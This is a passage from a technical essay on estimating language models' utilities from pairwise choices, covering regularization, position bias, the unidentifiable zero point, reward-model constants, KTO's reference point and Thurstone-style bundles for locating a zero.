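Language models often produce such one-sided results because their answers vary so little. Even with 20 answers per pair, an outcome with a true win rate of 99% wins all 20 comparisons 82% of the time. Adaptive sampling helps because it compares outcomes with similar utilities, so each sometimes wins. But it can't help if the worst outcome loses every time, even to the second worst.

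Software still returns finite numbers in these cases because something in the procedure stops the estimates from growing. One common method is regularization, which penalizes extreme values or, in a simple version, adds a few imaginary answers to each side. The following table shows how imaginary answers affect the gap between two items when one won every comparison.

| Real answers | Imaginary answers added to each side | Adjusted win rate | Estimated gap |
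|---|---|---|---|
| 20 out of 20 | 0.1 | 99.5% | 2.58 |
| 20 out of 20 | 0.5 | 97.6% | 1.98 |
| 20 out of 20 | 1 | 95.5% | 1.69 |
| 200 out of 200 | 0.5 | 99.8% | 2.81 |

The first three rows describe the same answers, yet the largest gap is about one and a half times the smallest. In the last row, asking more questions also widens the gap, although the language model's behaviour is unchanged. Distances near the ends of a scale can therefore depend heavily on the researcher's settings, and so can anything calculated from them, such as how many units of one good a model would exchange for another. Regularization can also hide a disconnected graph, because a penalty on large values pulls the average of each separate piece towards zero. The pieces then appear to have similar values even though no comparison links them.

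Standardizing the means, as *Extracting Utility Functions from LLMs* does, makes the problem harder to see. If the answers are one-sided and perfectly consistent, the means can't spread out without limit, so the σs shrink towards zero. The tutorial adds 0.00001 to the variance of each difference to avoid dividing by zero. With σs this small, any set of means in the right order would fit the answers almost perfectly, and the reported spacing would depend on where the algorithm started and how long it ran.

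### Position bias

When GPT-4o has no clear preference, it often answers "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet often answers "B". Mazeika and colleagues found this in pairs where neither outcome got as much as 70% of the answers. The main experiment always labelled the first option A, so the bias could be towards the letter or its position.

A random-utility model can include position bias as an extra term β, which is positive if the respondent favours the first option. When i comes first,

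P(i over j) = Φ( (μᵢ − μⱼ + β) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²) )

and when i comes second,

P(i over j) = Φ( (μᵢ − μⱼ − β) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²) )

Suppose the gap between A and B is 0.6, and β and the standard deviation of the difference are both 1. A beats B 94.5% of the time when A comes first (Φ(1.6) = 0.945), but only 34.5% of the time when A comes second (Φ(−0.4) = 0.345).

Averaging the two win rates, as Mazeika and colleagues did, gives 64.5%. The main benefit of averaging is that neither item gains from the order if the two are equally good, because the average is then exactly 50%. But when the items differ, the average is too close to 50%. A win rate of 64.5% corresponds to a gap of 0.37 instead of 0.6.

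| Pair | True gap | Gap after averaging, β = 1 | Gap after averaging, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.6 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| A–C | 1.5 | 1.01 | 0.40 |
| A–D | 2.3 | 1.66 | 0.87 |

Averaging keeps the items in the right order but shrinks small gaps more than large ones. The true distance from A to D is 3.8 times the distance from A to B. After averaging, the ratio appears to be 4.5 when β is 1 and about 9 when β is 2.

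A researcher can avoid this distortion by keeping the two orders separate and converting each win rate to a gap before averaging. The two gaps are 1.6 and −0.4. Their average is 0.6, the true gap, and half their difference is 1, which is β. In a full analysis, one would use the formulas with β in the log-likelihood and estimate β along with the utilities. A single β might not be enough, though, because a language model's position bias can differ from one question to the next.

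Failing to balance the order of the options is much worse, because held-out accuracy then can't rule out position bias. In *Extracting Utility Functions from LLMs*, the gamble with the lower number is always option A. A respondent that answered "A" every time without reading the question would seem to prefer gamble 0 to all the others, gamble 1 to all but gamble 0, and so on. The fitted scale would then predict every held-out answer correctly.

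### Does position bias undermine the utilities?

After *Utility Engineering* appeared, critics pointed out that for some questions the order of the options influenced the answer more than the outcomes did. They took this as a sign that the preferences were weak and that the experiment might be measuring something else.

Mazeika and colleagues replied that position bias is how a language model expresses indifference when it has to choose. Given a choice between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car in both orders when they lowered it to $1,000. So GPT-4o responded to the value of the options, and of the three sums, order changed its choice only at $3,000. The researchers also fitted utilities with and without averaging over the two orders, and averaging clearly improved held-out accuracy for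 many models.

The improvement shows that averaging is useful, but it is weak evidence of indifference. Removing any influence unrelated to the outcomes should make choices easier to predict, whether that influence expressed indifference or was just a bias. The car example also fits both explanations, because GPT-4o would give the same six answers if it slightly preferred $3,000 to the car but had a strong bias towards "A".

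A small increase in the offer could help to show whether GPT-4o is exactly indifferent between $3,000 and the car. If it is, and it prefers more money to less, it should choose $3,300 over the car in both orders. If it still answers "A" both times, then either position bias outweighs a real preference or the model has no settled way to compare cars with money. Averaging the two orders would then record the car as tied with both sums, even though the model prefers $3,300 to $3,000.

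Another defence, which works fairly well only when the bias is mild, is that the order of the options is one more source of the variance that the Thurstonian model already allows for. If a random influence with a standard deviation of 1 replaced a β of 1 in the table, the gap between A and B would appear as 0.42, close to the 0.37 that averaging gives. With a standard deviation of 2 the gap would appear as 0.27, whereas averaging with a β of 2 gives 0.10. A normal distribution describes a strong position bias poorly because the bias shifts every answer by a fixed amount in a known direction.

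Order effects probably distort GPT-4o's utilities only to a limited extent. A pair decided by position alone would have a confidence of only 50%, and GPT-4o's average confidence is 90.3%, so position alone can have decided at most about a fifth of the pairs in the data. The ranking of clearly different outcomes should still be reliable, but the gaps between neighbouring outcomes are less so. Smaller language models show stronger order effects, so their utilities warrant more caution.

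### How certain are the estimates?

The standard error of an estimated mean describes how much the estimate would vary if the researcher repeated the experiment. Collecting more answers reduces the standard error but leaves the item's σ about the same.

The standard error depends on how steeply the log-likelihood falls on both sides of its maximum. A steep fall gives a small standard error because only a narrow range of values fits the answers well. For a single pair with 15 wins out of 20, the estimated gap is 0.67 and its standard error is about 0.30, so the true gap could plausibly be between 0.1 and 1.3. A full fit is more precise because it combines many comparisons for each item.

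The bootstrap estimates the same uncertainty by simulation. The researcher draws a new dataset of the same size from the original, allowing repeats, and fits the utilities again. After this has been done hundreds of times, the spread of the fitted utilities measures the uncertainty. Mazeika and colleagues used bootstrap confidence intervals for most of their main results.

The bootstrap result depends on whether the researcher redraws individual answers or whole pairs. If an outcome won all 20 answers for a pair, redrawing those answers always gives 20 wins, so the bootstrap would wrongly suggest that the win rate is certain. Redrawing whole pairs avoids this, but it may leave out a comparison that connected two parts of the graph. It also treats the pairs as a random sample, although adaptive sampling selected them based on earlier answers.

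Neither method accounts for the uncertainty that comes from the wording of the prompt. Collecting 2,000 answers to the same wording instead of 20 would make the standard error very small, but a different wording might still produce a different preference.

Suppose rewording a question typically changes the gap between two outcomes' estimated utilities by 0.3, and the sampling error with 20 answers is also 0.3. With one wording and 20 answers, the total error is √(0.3² + 0.3²), or about 0.42. Collecting 2,000 answers to the same wording reduces it to 0.30. Collecting two answers to each of ten wordings reduces it to 0.31 with a hundredth as many answers.

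Mazeika and colleagues tested other wordings on GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, rephrased the request, replaced A and B with labels such as Red and Blue, and placed the question after long passages of software engineering work. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly. This supports the overall ranking, but the utilities of individual outcomes can still differ between versions. If the standardized utilities from two versions have a correlation of 0.99, an outcome's utility typically differs by about 0.14. With a correlation of 0.95, it typically differs by about 0.32.

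## Why can pairwise choices not fix the zero point?

Pairwise choices can't locate the zero point because adding the same number to every utility changes none of the choice probabilities. Asking more questions, in more wordings, only gives more precise estimates of the gaps between items.

### The proof

In the Thurstonian model, the probability of choosing i over j depends on the difference between their means, divided by the standard deviation of that difference. Suppose we replace every mean μ with aμ + b and every standard deviation σ with aσ, where a is any positive number and b is any number at all. The quotient becomes

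((aμᵢ + b) − (aμⱼ + b)) / √(a²σᵢ² + a²σⱼ²) = (μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²)

The a and both b's cancel, so every choice probability and the likelihood of any set of answers stay the same.

In the four-item example, the fitted means are 1.1 for writing up good news (A), 0.5 for debugging (B), −0.4 for the tedious task (C) and −1.2 for being insulted (D). Adding 2 to each gives 3.1, 2.5, 1.6 and 0.8, so all four interactions look good. Subtracting 2 gives −0.9, −1.5, −2.4 and −3.2, so all four look bad. A beats B 72.6% of the time on all three scales. A model that enjoyed everything could therefore make the same choices as one that suffered from everything, however many pairwise questions they were asked.

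Fitting software has to use one of these equally good scales. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), for example, requires the scores to add up to zero. A penalty on large values also sets a zero. In both cases the zero comes from the researcher's method, and collecting ten times as many answers would not make it any less arbitrary.

Many results don't need a zero point. Mazeika and colleagues calculated exchange rates between goods and found that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. An exchange rate depends on which quantities of two goods have equal utility, and equal utilities remain equal when we add the same constant to both. The utility of having none of a good can't serve as the zero point here, because the researchers modelled utility as a constant plus a multiple of the logarithm of the quantity,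 and the logarithm falls to minus infinity as the quantity approaches zero.

### Why lotteries don't help

A lottery is an option with several possible outcomes, each with a known probability. A respondent has the expected utility property if the utility of a lottery equals the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Mazeika and colleagues tested language models for this property by having them compare lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, with other outcomes. The fitted utility of a lottery was closer to the weighted average in larger models.

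Lotteries can measure the spacing of a scale without any assumption about how choices fluctuate. If the model in the four-item example has the expected utility property, it should be indifferent between debugging for certain and a lottery with a 74% chance of writing up good news and a 26% chance of being insulted. This indifference implies that debugging lies 74% of the way from D to A.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) questions whether pairwise comparisons alone define any true numerical reward beyond an ordering. The expected utility property partly answers this doubt. If a respondent has it, the distances between utilities are also meaningful, because they determine which gambles the respondent would accept.

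The zero remains undetermined, however. If we add 0.6 to every utility, the lottery's utility rises from 0.5 to 1.1, and so does that of debugging. In general, if p is the probability of an outcome and U is its utility,

Σ p(aU + b) = a Σ pU + b

The probabilities add up to 1, so the lottery gains exactly one b, the same as any certain outcome. (A bundle, which offers several items together, can behave differently because each item may bring its own b.)

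Loss aversion is a partial exception. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) summarizes prospect theory, in which people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point. In the experiments behind the theory, a typical person gave a loss 2.25 times the weight of an equal gain. Such a person would refuse an even chance of winning or losing $100, but would hardly mind swapping a certain gain of $1,000 for an even chance of gaining $900 or $1,100. A researcher could vary the amounts to find the reference point, which is the sum around which the person becomes this cautious.

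This method needs a quantity such as money, so that the researcher can look for the point where the person's attitude to risk changes. It also assumes that the person is loss-averse. The point it finds is usually the person's current situation, which may be good or bad.

### Centring on the mean

When a researcher centres the scale on the average of the fitted means, as in the four-item example, adding or removing items can change the signs of the other items' means. In the following table, E is a fifth interaction, hours of abuse, with a mean of −2.5 on the original scale.

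| Interaction | All four | Without D | With E added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: writing up good news | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| B: debugging a program | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| C: a tedious task | −0.4 | −0.8 | 0.1 |
| D: being insulted | −1.2 | – | −0.7 |
| E: hours of abuse | – | – | −2.0 |

Without D, the remaining three means average 0.4, so each falls by 0.4. Adding E lowers the average to −0.5, which raises the other items by 0.5 and makes the tedious task slightly positive. The tedious task's distances from A and B are the same in every column.

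The standard error of an estimate also depends on where the researcher puts the zero. Suppose a researcher puts it at the average of the four items and reports C's mean as −0.4 with a standard error of 0.1. The standard error measures the uncertainty in C's distance from that average. A confidence interval entirely below zero is good evidence that C is worse than the average, but no evidence that C is bad. If the researcher had put the zero at C instead, the same answers would give C a mean of 0 and a standard error of 0.

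The organizers of a chess or language model leaderboard set its zero point by convention. They might start every newcomer at 1,000 points, or permanently assign that score to one well-known model. On the usual Elo scale, a rescaled Bradley–Terry model, a 200-point lead means an expected win rate of 76%, whether the scores are 1,200 and 1,000 or 200 and 0. Readers rarely take a positive score to mean that a chess player is good, but this mistake is easier to make with utilities, because "positive" and "negative" also commonly mean good and bad.

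### Comparing two models

A utility of +2 in one language model is not comparable with +2 in another, because each scale has its own origin and unit. If both scales are standardized, +2 means two standard deviations above the average item on the list. But one model might like everything on the list while the other dislikes everything, so the same +2 could describe something the first model likes a lot and something the second mildly dislikes.

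The units cause a separate problem when comparing two models, because one model's utilities may be more spread out only because it answers more consistently. Rescaling both sets of utilities to the same spread doesn't solve this, since it also removes any real difference in how strong their preferences are.

Mazeika and colleagues compared the utilities of different models and found that more capable models had more similar utilities. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional and −1 when they are exactly opposed. Changing the unit doesn't affect cosine similarity, but moving the zero point can change it a lot. Suppose a second model has almost the opposite preferences to the one in the four-item example, with means of −1.2, −0.4, 0.5 and 1.1 for A to D. The cosine similarity between the two models is −0.99. Adding 3 to every utility in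 both models raises it to 0.84, so two models with nearly opposite preferences appear to agree.

If each model's utilities are centred on their own average, the cosine similarity between the two lists equals their ordinary correlation, which doesn't depend on the zero point or unit chosen for either list. But a correlation measures only whether two models favour the same items. To tell which model is better off, a researcher would need a zero point for each model and, to compare the amounts, a common unit as well.

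### The free constant in reward models

Developers usually train reward models on pairs of responses to the same prompt. No comparison links responses to different prompts, so the comparison graph has a separate piece for every prompt. Training on 10,000 prompts therefore leaves 10,000 undetermined constants instead of one.

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) proves that adding any number c(x) to the scores of all responses to a prompt x does not change the Bradley–Terry loss, which training minimizes.

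Suppose a reward model scores two answers to a cooking question at 2.0 and 1.0, and two answers to a legal question at 0.6 and −0.2. A developer who accepts everything above 1.5 would accept only the first cooking answer. Adding 2 to both legal answers' scores raises them to 2.6 and 1.8, so the developer would accept both. The reward model still ranks the answers to each question in the same order and fits its training data equally well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, concludes that a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device".

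In practice, a reward model uses the same neural network for every prompt, so what it learns from one prompt affects its scores on others, and the constants aren't random. Scores may well be higher for prompts that have better answers, but the training data don't guarantee it.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested how well cut-offs carry over from one set of prompts to another. They used six reward models and HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Cut-offs that kept 30% of the responses in one half of the data kept 26% to 35% in the other half. On a second dataset, HelpSteer2, the same cut-offs kept 46% to 60% for five of the six models. Some of that increase may be justified, since the responses in HelpSteer2 came from different sources and may be better.

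### Reference answers as a zero

A developer can remove the free constant c(x) by generating several reference answers to the same prompt, averaging their scores and subtracting that average from the response's score. Since c(x) is part of every score for that prompt, it cancels. A score of zero then means that the response is as good as the average reference answer.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried this on 378 HelpSteer prompts with four responses each, using twelve reference answers per prompt from two small language models. They kept the highest-scoring 30% of responses and checked how helpful people had rated them. Subtracting the reference average lowered the mean rating of the selected responses for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. It also lowered the rating when Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 did the scoring.

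The loss arose because the reference answers are better for some prompts than for others. On an easy prompt, the reference answers are good, so even a very good response scores only slightly above zero. A mediocre response to a hard prompt can score higher because the reference answers are worse. After the subtraction, the selection contained fewer responses to the prompts with the best candidates and more to the prompts with the worst candidates.

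The largest loss occurred in a reward model trained only on pairwise comparisons. Its undetermined constants must have contained useful information about which prompts had good responses, and subtracting a reference average removed it. The subtraction does no harm when choosing the best response to a single prompt, but it might when selecting responses from a whole dataset.

Ratings can supply the zero point that pairwise comparisons lack. The same researchers trained some reward models to match the average human rating for each prompt, and others to match only the differences in ratings within a prompt. At the larger of the two model sizes they tested, the models trained on the averages selected responses rated 0.12 points higher. They ranked responses to the same prompt slightly less accurately (75.3% compared with 76.1%), so a test of ranking alone would have favoured the models that selected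 lower-rated responses.

### The reference point in Kahneman–Tversky optimization

Ethayarajh and colleagues used prospect theory's reference point in a training method called Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO). Each training example is a single response labeled "desirable" or "undesirable". *MR-Align* (2025) builds on KTO to make reasoning models more factually accurate.

KTO measures the reward of a response by how much more probable training has made it. If the original language model gave a response a probability of 1% and the trained model gives it 2%, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69. The reference point, z₀, is the average reward of the responses that the trained model would itself produce to the prompt. A response with a reward r has the value

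σ(β(r − z₀))

if its label is "desirable", and σ(β(z₀ − r)) if its label is "undesirable". Here σ is the logistic function, not a standard deviation, and β controls how quickly the value levels off. Training tries to raise these values, so it pushes desirable responses above the reference point and undesirable ones below it.

Calculating z₀ exactly would be slow, because the model would have to generate new responses throughout training. The researchers instead take a small batch of examples and pair each prompt with the response to the next prompt. They average the rewards of these mismatched pairs, replace the result with zero if it is negative, and use it as the reference point for the whole batch. They acknowledge that this estimate is biased, but leaving z₀ out lowered the trained model's results by 4.0 percentage points on a mathematics test and by 3.6 on a set of difficult reasoning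 tasks.

The paper also proves that preferences can't determine these values. If we add a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt and keep z₀ fixed, the predicted preferences stay the same but the values change.

In KTO, the information about good and bad comes from the labels. When only pairwise data are available, Ethayarajh and colleagues label the winner of each pair desirable and the loser undesirable, which they call a naive assumption. If both responses give dangerous medical advice, the less dangerous one is still labeled desirable. Training may still work well, but a reward above z₀ then doesn't show that a response is good.

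Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, collect the missing information by letting labelers reject every response. Their zero is the point at which a response is as attractive as rejecting them all, so a positive score means "acceptable". They tested this only on computer-written film reviews with simulated labels. Even with this zero, picking the highest-scoring of many responses was risky, because a high score is sometimes an overestimate. For 1,000 prompts, the number of unacceptable reviews that scored above zero rose from 104 with one candidate per prompt to 210 when the system chose the best of 32.

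### What the zero could mean

As Williams notes, estimating a zero point let Ren and colleagues treat the utilities in *AI Wellbeing* as positive or negative. But "positive" has several senses, and the tedious task in the four-item example could be positive in one and negative in another.

If zero means a neutral feeling, the task has negative utility when it is unpleasant. Zero can also mean the status quo, in which case the sign depends on what would have happened otherwise. The task is a loss of 0.9 compared with debugging and a gain of 0.8 compared with being insulted. Pairwise choices are enough to calculate both numbers, as long as the status quo is one of the items. But a positive utility then means only that the task is better than the status quo, and the task may still be terrible if the status quo is terrible.

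Zero can also mean non-existence. For a person, this means comparing living with being dead or never having lived. For a single conversation, it might mean comparing having the conversation with not having it. Finally, zero can mean the lowest acceptable level, which depends on the purpose. Rho and Lee expect people to set a higher bar for a factual answer than for creative writing.

Research on people shows that these zeros can be far apart. The Happier Lives Institute collected eight estimates of the neutral point on a scale from 0 to 10, some from unpublished surveys.

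| What the researchers asked about | Respondents | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The balance between satisfied and dissatisfied | 128, UK | 5.30 |
| When life is no longer worth living | 79, UK | 1.26 |
| When life is worse than dying | 70, Ghana and Kenya | 0.56 |
| When they would prefer being alive to being dead | 35, probably UK | 2.49 |
| The minimum acceptable level for living an extra year | 101, probably UK | 6.05 |
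| Policies that save people from dying | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK | 2.39 |
| Policies that save people from non-existence | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK | 2.54 |
| Trade-offs between length and quality of life | 75, UK | 2.00 |

The first two estimates come from the same pilot survey and life satisfaction scale, so differences between countries or scales can't explain the four-point gap between them. The respondents apparently thought that a life could be fairly unsatisfying and still well worth living. The estimate for an acceptable extra year is higher than the one for neutral satisfaction, but that survey used a different scale, which combined pain, happiness and other things. Several of the samples are small, and some respondents may have misunderstood such unusual questions.

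The eight estimates average 2.82, but this average is hard to interpret because it combines answers to different questions, about satisfaction, death and acceptability. More respondents would make each row more precise but wouldn't show which row to use, which depends partly on what wellbeing is. The Institute suggests that if wellbeing consists of happiness, the neutral point on a happiness scale might be 5, the level at which someone is neither happy nor unhappy. If it consists of being satisfied with one's life, people may be entitled to decide for themselves where the neutral point lies.

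The choice of neutral point can change how a charity or a government spends its money. In the Institute's example, saving someone's life gives them another 30 years at a wellbeing of 7 out of 10. If the neutral point is 5, each year counts for 2 points and the benefit is 60. If it is 2, each year counts for 5 points and the benefit is 150, two and a half times as much.

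## How can bundles reveal a zero point?

Adding a good thing to an option makes it better, and adding a bad thing makes it worse. Researchers can therefore look for the zero point by offering two or more items together as a bundle. In the four-item example, a language model prefers a tedious task (C) to being insulted (D), which could mean that it likes the task or only that it minds the task less. If the model also prefers the task and the insult together to the insult alone, adding the task improved the option, so the task seems to have positive value.

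In this method, an item has zero utility if the respondent doesn't care whether an option includes it, so the item is compared with going without it. Going without a birthday present means not receiving it. Going without a conversation is less clearly defined, because the answer may depend on what the respondent imagines happening instead. For example, a tedious task may seem bad to someone who would otherwise be resting but good to someone who would otherwise be waiting in silence.

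### Thurstone's birthday presents

In 1932 the psychologist Paul Horst published *A Method for Determining the Absolute Affective Value of a Series of Stimulus Situations*. Here, a situation's absolute value is its distance from neutral, positive if the situation is pleasant and negative if it is unpleasant.

Thurstone took up the problem twenty years later. In *The Measurement of Value*, a lecture from 1952, he described an experiment still in progress. Several hundred people chose between possible birthday presents, and their choices gave each present a position on the fitted scale. They also answered questions such as whether they would rather receive presents A and B or present C.

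Thurstone expected the second kind of question to locate the zero point, because the value of two presents together should equal the sum of their separate values. Suppose two presents are at 3 and 2 on a scale with an arbitrary zero, and people like the two together exactly as much as a third present at 4. These numbers don't add up, since 3 + 2 is 5. Subtracting 1 from each gives 2, 1 and 3, which do add up, and no other shift works. The zero point is therefore at 1 on the original scale.

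The calculation fails if a present adds less value when someone already has another. Thurstone thought diminishing returns would probably be too small to notice with only four or five objects. He and Lyle Jones published the study in 1957 as *The Rational Origin for Measuring Subjective Values*, where "rational origin" means a zero that is not arbitrary. Thurstone concluded that the experiment had located a zero point of utility and had shown that subjective values are additive.

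Shuford, Jones and Bock (1960), in *A Rational Origin Obtained by the Method of Contingent Paired Comparisons*, used choices between lotteries to measure four of the same presents. Lotteries alone do not determine a zero, but the researchers measured each present's utility relative to receiving nothing. They found the same zero and unit as the earlier experiment. This is good evidence that the values of the presents added, because lottery choices depend on how people weigh probabilities and not on how they value two presents together.

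But presents may be an unusually easy case. Someone who receives an unwanted lamp can put it in a cupboard, so a bad present hardly spoils a good one. An insult in the middle of a conversation is harder to ignore. Presents are also mostly things that people want, so the experiment provides little evidence about how bad things combine.

Thurstone did consider one bundle that contains something bad, a purchase. He described its utility as the utility of the object, which is normally positive, plus the utility of the price, which is negative. If a buyer can't decide whether to buy a coat for $80, the two utilities roughly cancel. Mixed bundles like this show how much of a bad thing it takes to offset a good one.

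### Calculating the zero from a bundle

On the fitted scale, the mean of an item is m = aU + b. Here U is the item's utility measured from the true zero, and a sets the unit of the scale. An item with U = 0 has a mean of b, so b is the position of the zero point. If utilities add, the bundle AB has the utility U(A) + U(B), and

m(A) + m(B) − m(AB) = [aU(A) + b] + [aU(B) + b] − [aU(A) + aU(B) + b] = b

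The two separate means contain b twice and the mean of the bundle contains it only once, so the difference between them is b.

In the four-item example, the fitted means are 1.1 for writing up good news (A), 0.5 for debugging (B), −0.4 for the tedious task (C) and −1.2 for the insult (D). Suppose the language model also compares these items with the bundles AB and CD, and the fit puts the bundles at 2.3 and −0.9. The first bundle gives a zero point of b = 1.1 + 0.5 − 2.3 = −0.7. The second gives b = −0.4 − 1.2 + 0.9, which is also −0.7. Measured from this zero, the four utilities are 1.8, 1.2, 0.3 and −0.5, so the tedious task is mildly good and only the insult is bad.

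Errors in the fitted means carry over to b. If each of the three means has an independent standard error of 0.1, the standard error of b is about 0.17, more than half the tedious task's utility of 0.3. Using more bundles reduces this error.

A researcher can also build the additive assumption into the random-utility model and estimate b together with the means. The probability of choosing A and B over C is then

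P(AB over C) = Φ( (m(A) + m(B) − b − m(C)) / s )

where s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two options. Four items can form six bundles of two, which makes ten options and 45 possible comparisons. If every difference has the same standard deviation, just four unknown numbers (three gaps and b) have to account for all 45 win rates. A poor fit would therefore be a warning that the values don't add.

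A zero point for each respondent also makes differences between respondents easier to interpret. Suppose two language models use the same unit, and the gap between debugging and the tedious task is 2 for one model and 1 for the other. The first model might enjoy debugging more, or it might dislike tedious work more. Pairwise choices between single items can't show which explanation is right, but a zero point for each model could. *Comparative judgments as an alternative to ratings* (Böckenholt, 2004) discusses this problem and presents three methods for recovering the zero point.

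### Which comparisons to make

Only comparisons between options with different numbers of items carry information about b. If a respondent compares AB with CD, each side contains two items, and b cancels:

m(AB) − m(CD) = m(A) + m(B) − m(C) − m(D)

If an experiment compares single items only with single items and pairs only with pairs, its comparison graph has two disconnected parts and the zero point remains undetermined.

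Comparing a bundle with one of its members is risky for a different reason. If the language model's utility for A happens to be high at the moment of choice, the utilities of both AB and A rise, so A's fluctuations cancel and only B's affect the choice. Suppose the difference between any two single items has a standard deviation of 1, so that each item has a standard deviation of about 0.71. The true gap between AB and A is 1.2, so the model would choose AB 95.5% of the time. An analysis that wrongly used a standard deviation of 1 for this comparison would infer a gap of 1.7. That would put AB at 2.8 and the zero at −1.2, making the insult look neutral.

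Asking, as Thurstone did, whether someone prefers A and B together or C avoids this overlap. The bundle still needs its own σ, because when two items fluctuate independently, their sum varies more than either one. In the same example, the difference between AB and C has a standard deviation of about 1.22. Treating it as 1 would shrink the gap from 2.7 to 2.2 and put the zero at −0.2 instead of −0.7, which would make the tedious task look bad.

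Bundles can also be so much better or worse than single items that the choices become one-sided. AB would beat the insult in about 99.8% of comparisons, which would reveal very little about the distance between their utilities. The researcher can add single items of very high or very low value, so that each bundle can be compared with some items close to it in value.

Another remedy is to ask how much better the preferred option is. *Measuring the intensity of emotions* describes a study in which people looked at pairs of disgusting pictures and indicated which was more disgusting and by how much, from "just barely noticeably more" to "extremely more". The paper explains that these graded comparisons can place items on a scale even when nobody confuses them. Like other comparisons, they don't locate the zero without further information, but they could help measure the distance between a bundle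 and a single item.

### When the parts don't add up

Suppose the language model finds debugging less enjoyable after writing up good news, so that AB is worth 0.5 less than the sum of its parts. The fitted mean of the bundle falls from 2.3 to 1.8, and the estimate of b rises from −0.7 to −0.2. The tedious task, at −0.4, is now below the estimated zero and looks bad, although nothing about it has changed.

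Any shortfall in the value of a bundle raises the estimated zero by the same amount. The tedious task is only 0.3 above the true zero, so a shortfall of more than 0.3 makes its estimated utility negative. If the parts improve each other, as a lamp and a light bulb do, the estimated zero is too low.

The error is worse if the respondent judges a bundle by the average of its parts. The average of A and B on the fitted scale is 0.8, so the formula gives b = 1.1 + 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.8. The average of C and D is −0.8, and the formula gives −0.8. The first estimate would make debugging look bad, and the second would make the tedious task look good. Neither estimate locates the zero, because an average lies between its parts wherever the zero is.

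People sometimes combine things this way. In 1965 the psychologist Norman Anderson asked people to rate how likable someone would be, given a list of adjectives. Adding two mildly favourable adjectives to two very favourable ones lowered the rating, whereas it would have risen if people had added up the adjectives. But four very favourable adjectives produced a higher rating than two, which a simple average doesn't predict. Anderson proposed that people average the adjectives with an initial impression, which counts for less as the list grows.

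Christopher Hsee found a similar effect with dinnerware in 1998. One set had 24 intact pieces, and a larger set had the same 24 pieces plus 16 others, nine of them broken. People who saw only one of the sets offered about $33 for the smaller set and $23 for the larger one, despite its seven extra intact pieces. Hsee called this the "less is better" effect. People who saw both sets together offered slightly more for the larger one.

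A pairwise comparison also presents both options together, so Hsee's result suggests that the effect may be weaker in such an experiment. But in Hsee's study, seeing the dishes side by side made it obvious that one set contained everything in the other. That may be much harder to notice when comparing two experiences.

In a 1993 experiment by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, people held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed slightly but remained unpleasant. About two thirds chose to repeat the longer trial. The extra unpleasant seconds made the whole experience seem better, probably because people remembered how it ended and paid little attention to how long it lasted.

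The cold-water result is a serious problem for estimating a zero from remembered experiences, because adding something bad made the option more attractive. The order of the parts may also matter, since a conversation with an insult and a tedious task ends worse when the insult comes last. Researchers can balance the two orders within each bundle, as they already do for the two options in a question. None of these experiments shows how a language model combines the parts of a bundle, so researchers have to test its answers separately.

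### Checking the estimate

A single bundle always gives an estimate of the zero, whether or not the values add. Comparing estimates from good, bad and mixed bundles helps check whether they do. The table below shows the estimates three bundles would give if the true zero were at −0.7. In the third column, the values add. In the fourth, each bundle is worth 80% of the sum of its parts, measured from the true zero. In the last, the respondent averages the values.

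| Bundle | Sum of the two fitted means | Estimated zero, adding | Estimated zero, 80% of the sum | Estimated zero, averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB (two good items) | 1.6 | −0.70 | −0.10 | 0.80 |
| AD (one good, one bad) | −0.1 | −0.70 | −0.44 | −0.05 |
| CD (the two lowest items) | −1.6 | −0.70 | −0.74 | −0.80 |

If the values add, all three bundles give the same estimate of the zero point. In the other two columns, the estimates rise with the sum of the fitted means, so a researcher who tested only AB would put the zero too high. CD's estimate is nearly right in the 80% column because its true utilities, 0.3 and −0.5, sum to −0.2, and taking 80% of that changes it by only 0.04.

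A regression can use the pattern to correct the estimate. The researcher fits the line

m(AB) = w(m(A) + m(B)) + c

to all the two-item bundles. The weight w is 1 if the values add and ½ if the respondent averages them. If each bundle is worth w times the sum of its parts, measured from the true zero, then c = b(1 − 2w). Rearranging this gives

b = c / (1 − 2w)

This is the fixed point of the line, so two items at this position would form a bundle at the same position. In the 80% column, the bundles have fitted means of 1.70, 0.34 and −0.86. The regression gives w = 0.8 and c = 0.42, so b = 0.42 / (1 − 1.6) = −0.7, which is the true zero.

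When w is exactly ½, the formula divides by zero and b is undefined, and when w is close to ½, the estimate is unreliable. If the true values are w = 0.55 and c = 0.07, the formula gives −0.7, but an error of 0.05 in c would move the estimate to −1.2 or −0.2. If w were 1, the same error would move the estimate by only 0.05. A researcher should therefore report the uncertainty in the fixed point as well as in w and c, since small errors in w and c can produce a very large error in the fixed point.

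Even a precise fixed point may not be the neutral point. In Anderson's model, suppose the respondent's initial impression I counts as much as one adjective. A single adjective with value x then produces the response (I + x)/2, and two adjectives with values x and y produce (I + x + y)/3. Writing the second response in terms of the single-adjective responses gives w = ⅔ and c = −I/3, so the regression's fixed point is I. If people expect strangers to be fairly likable, a fairly likable person will appear to have a value of zero.

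### Noise and the cost of combining

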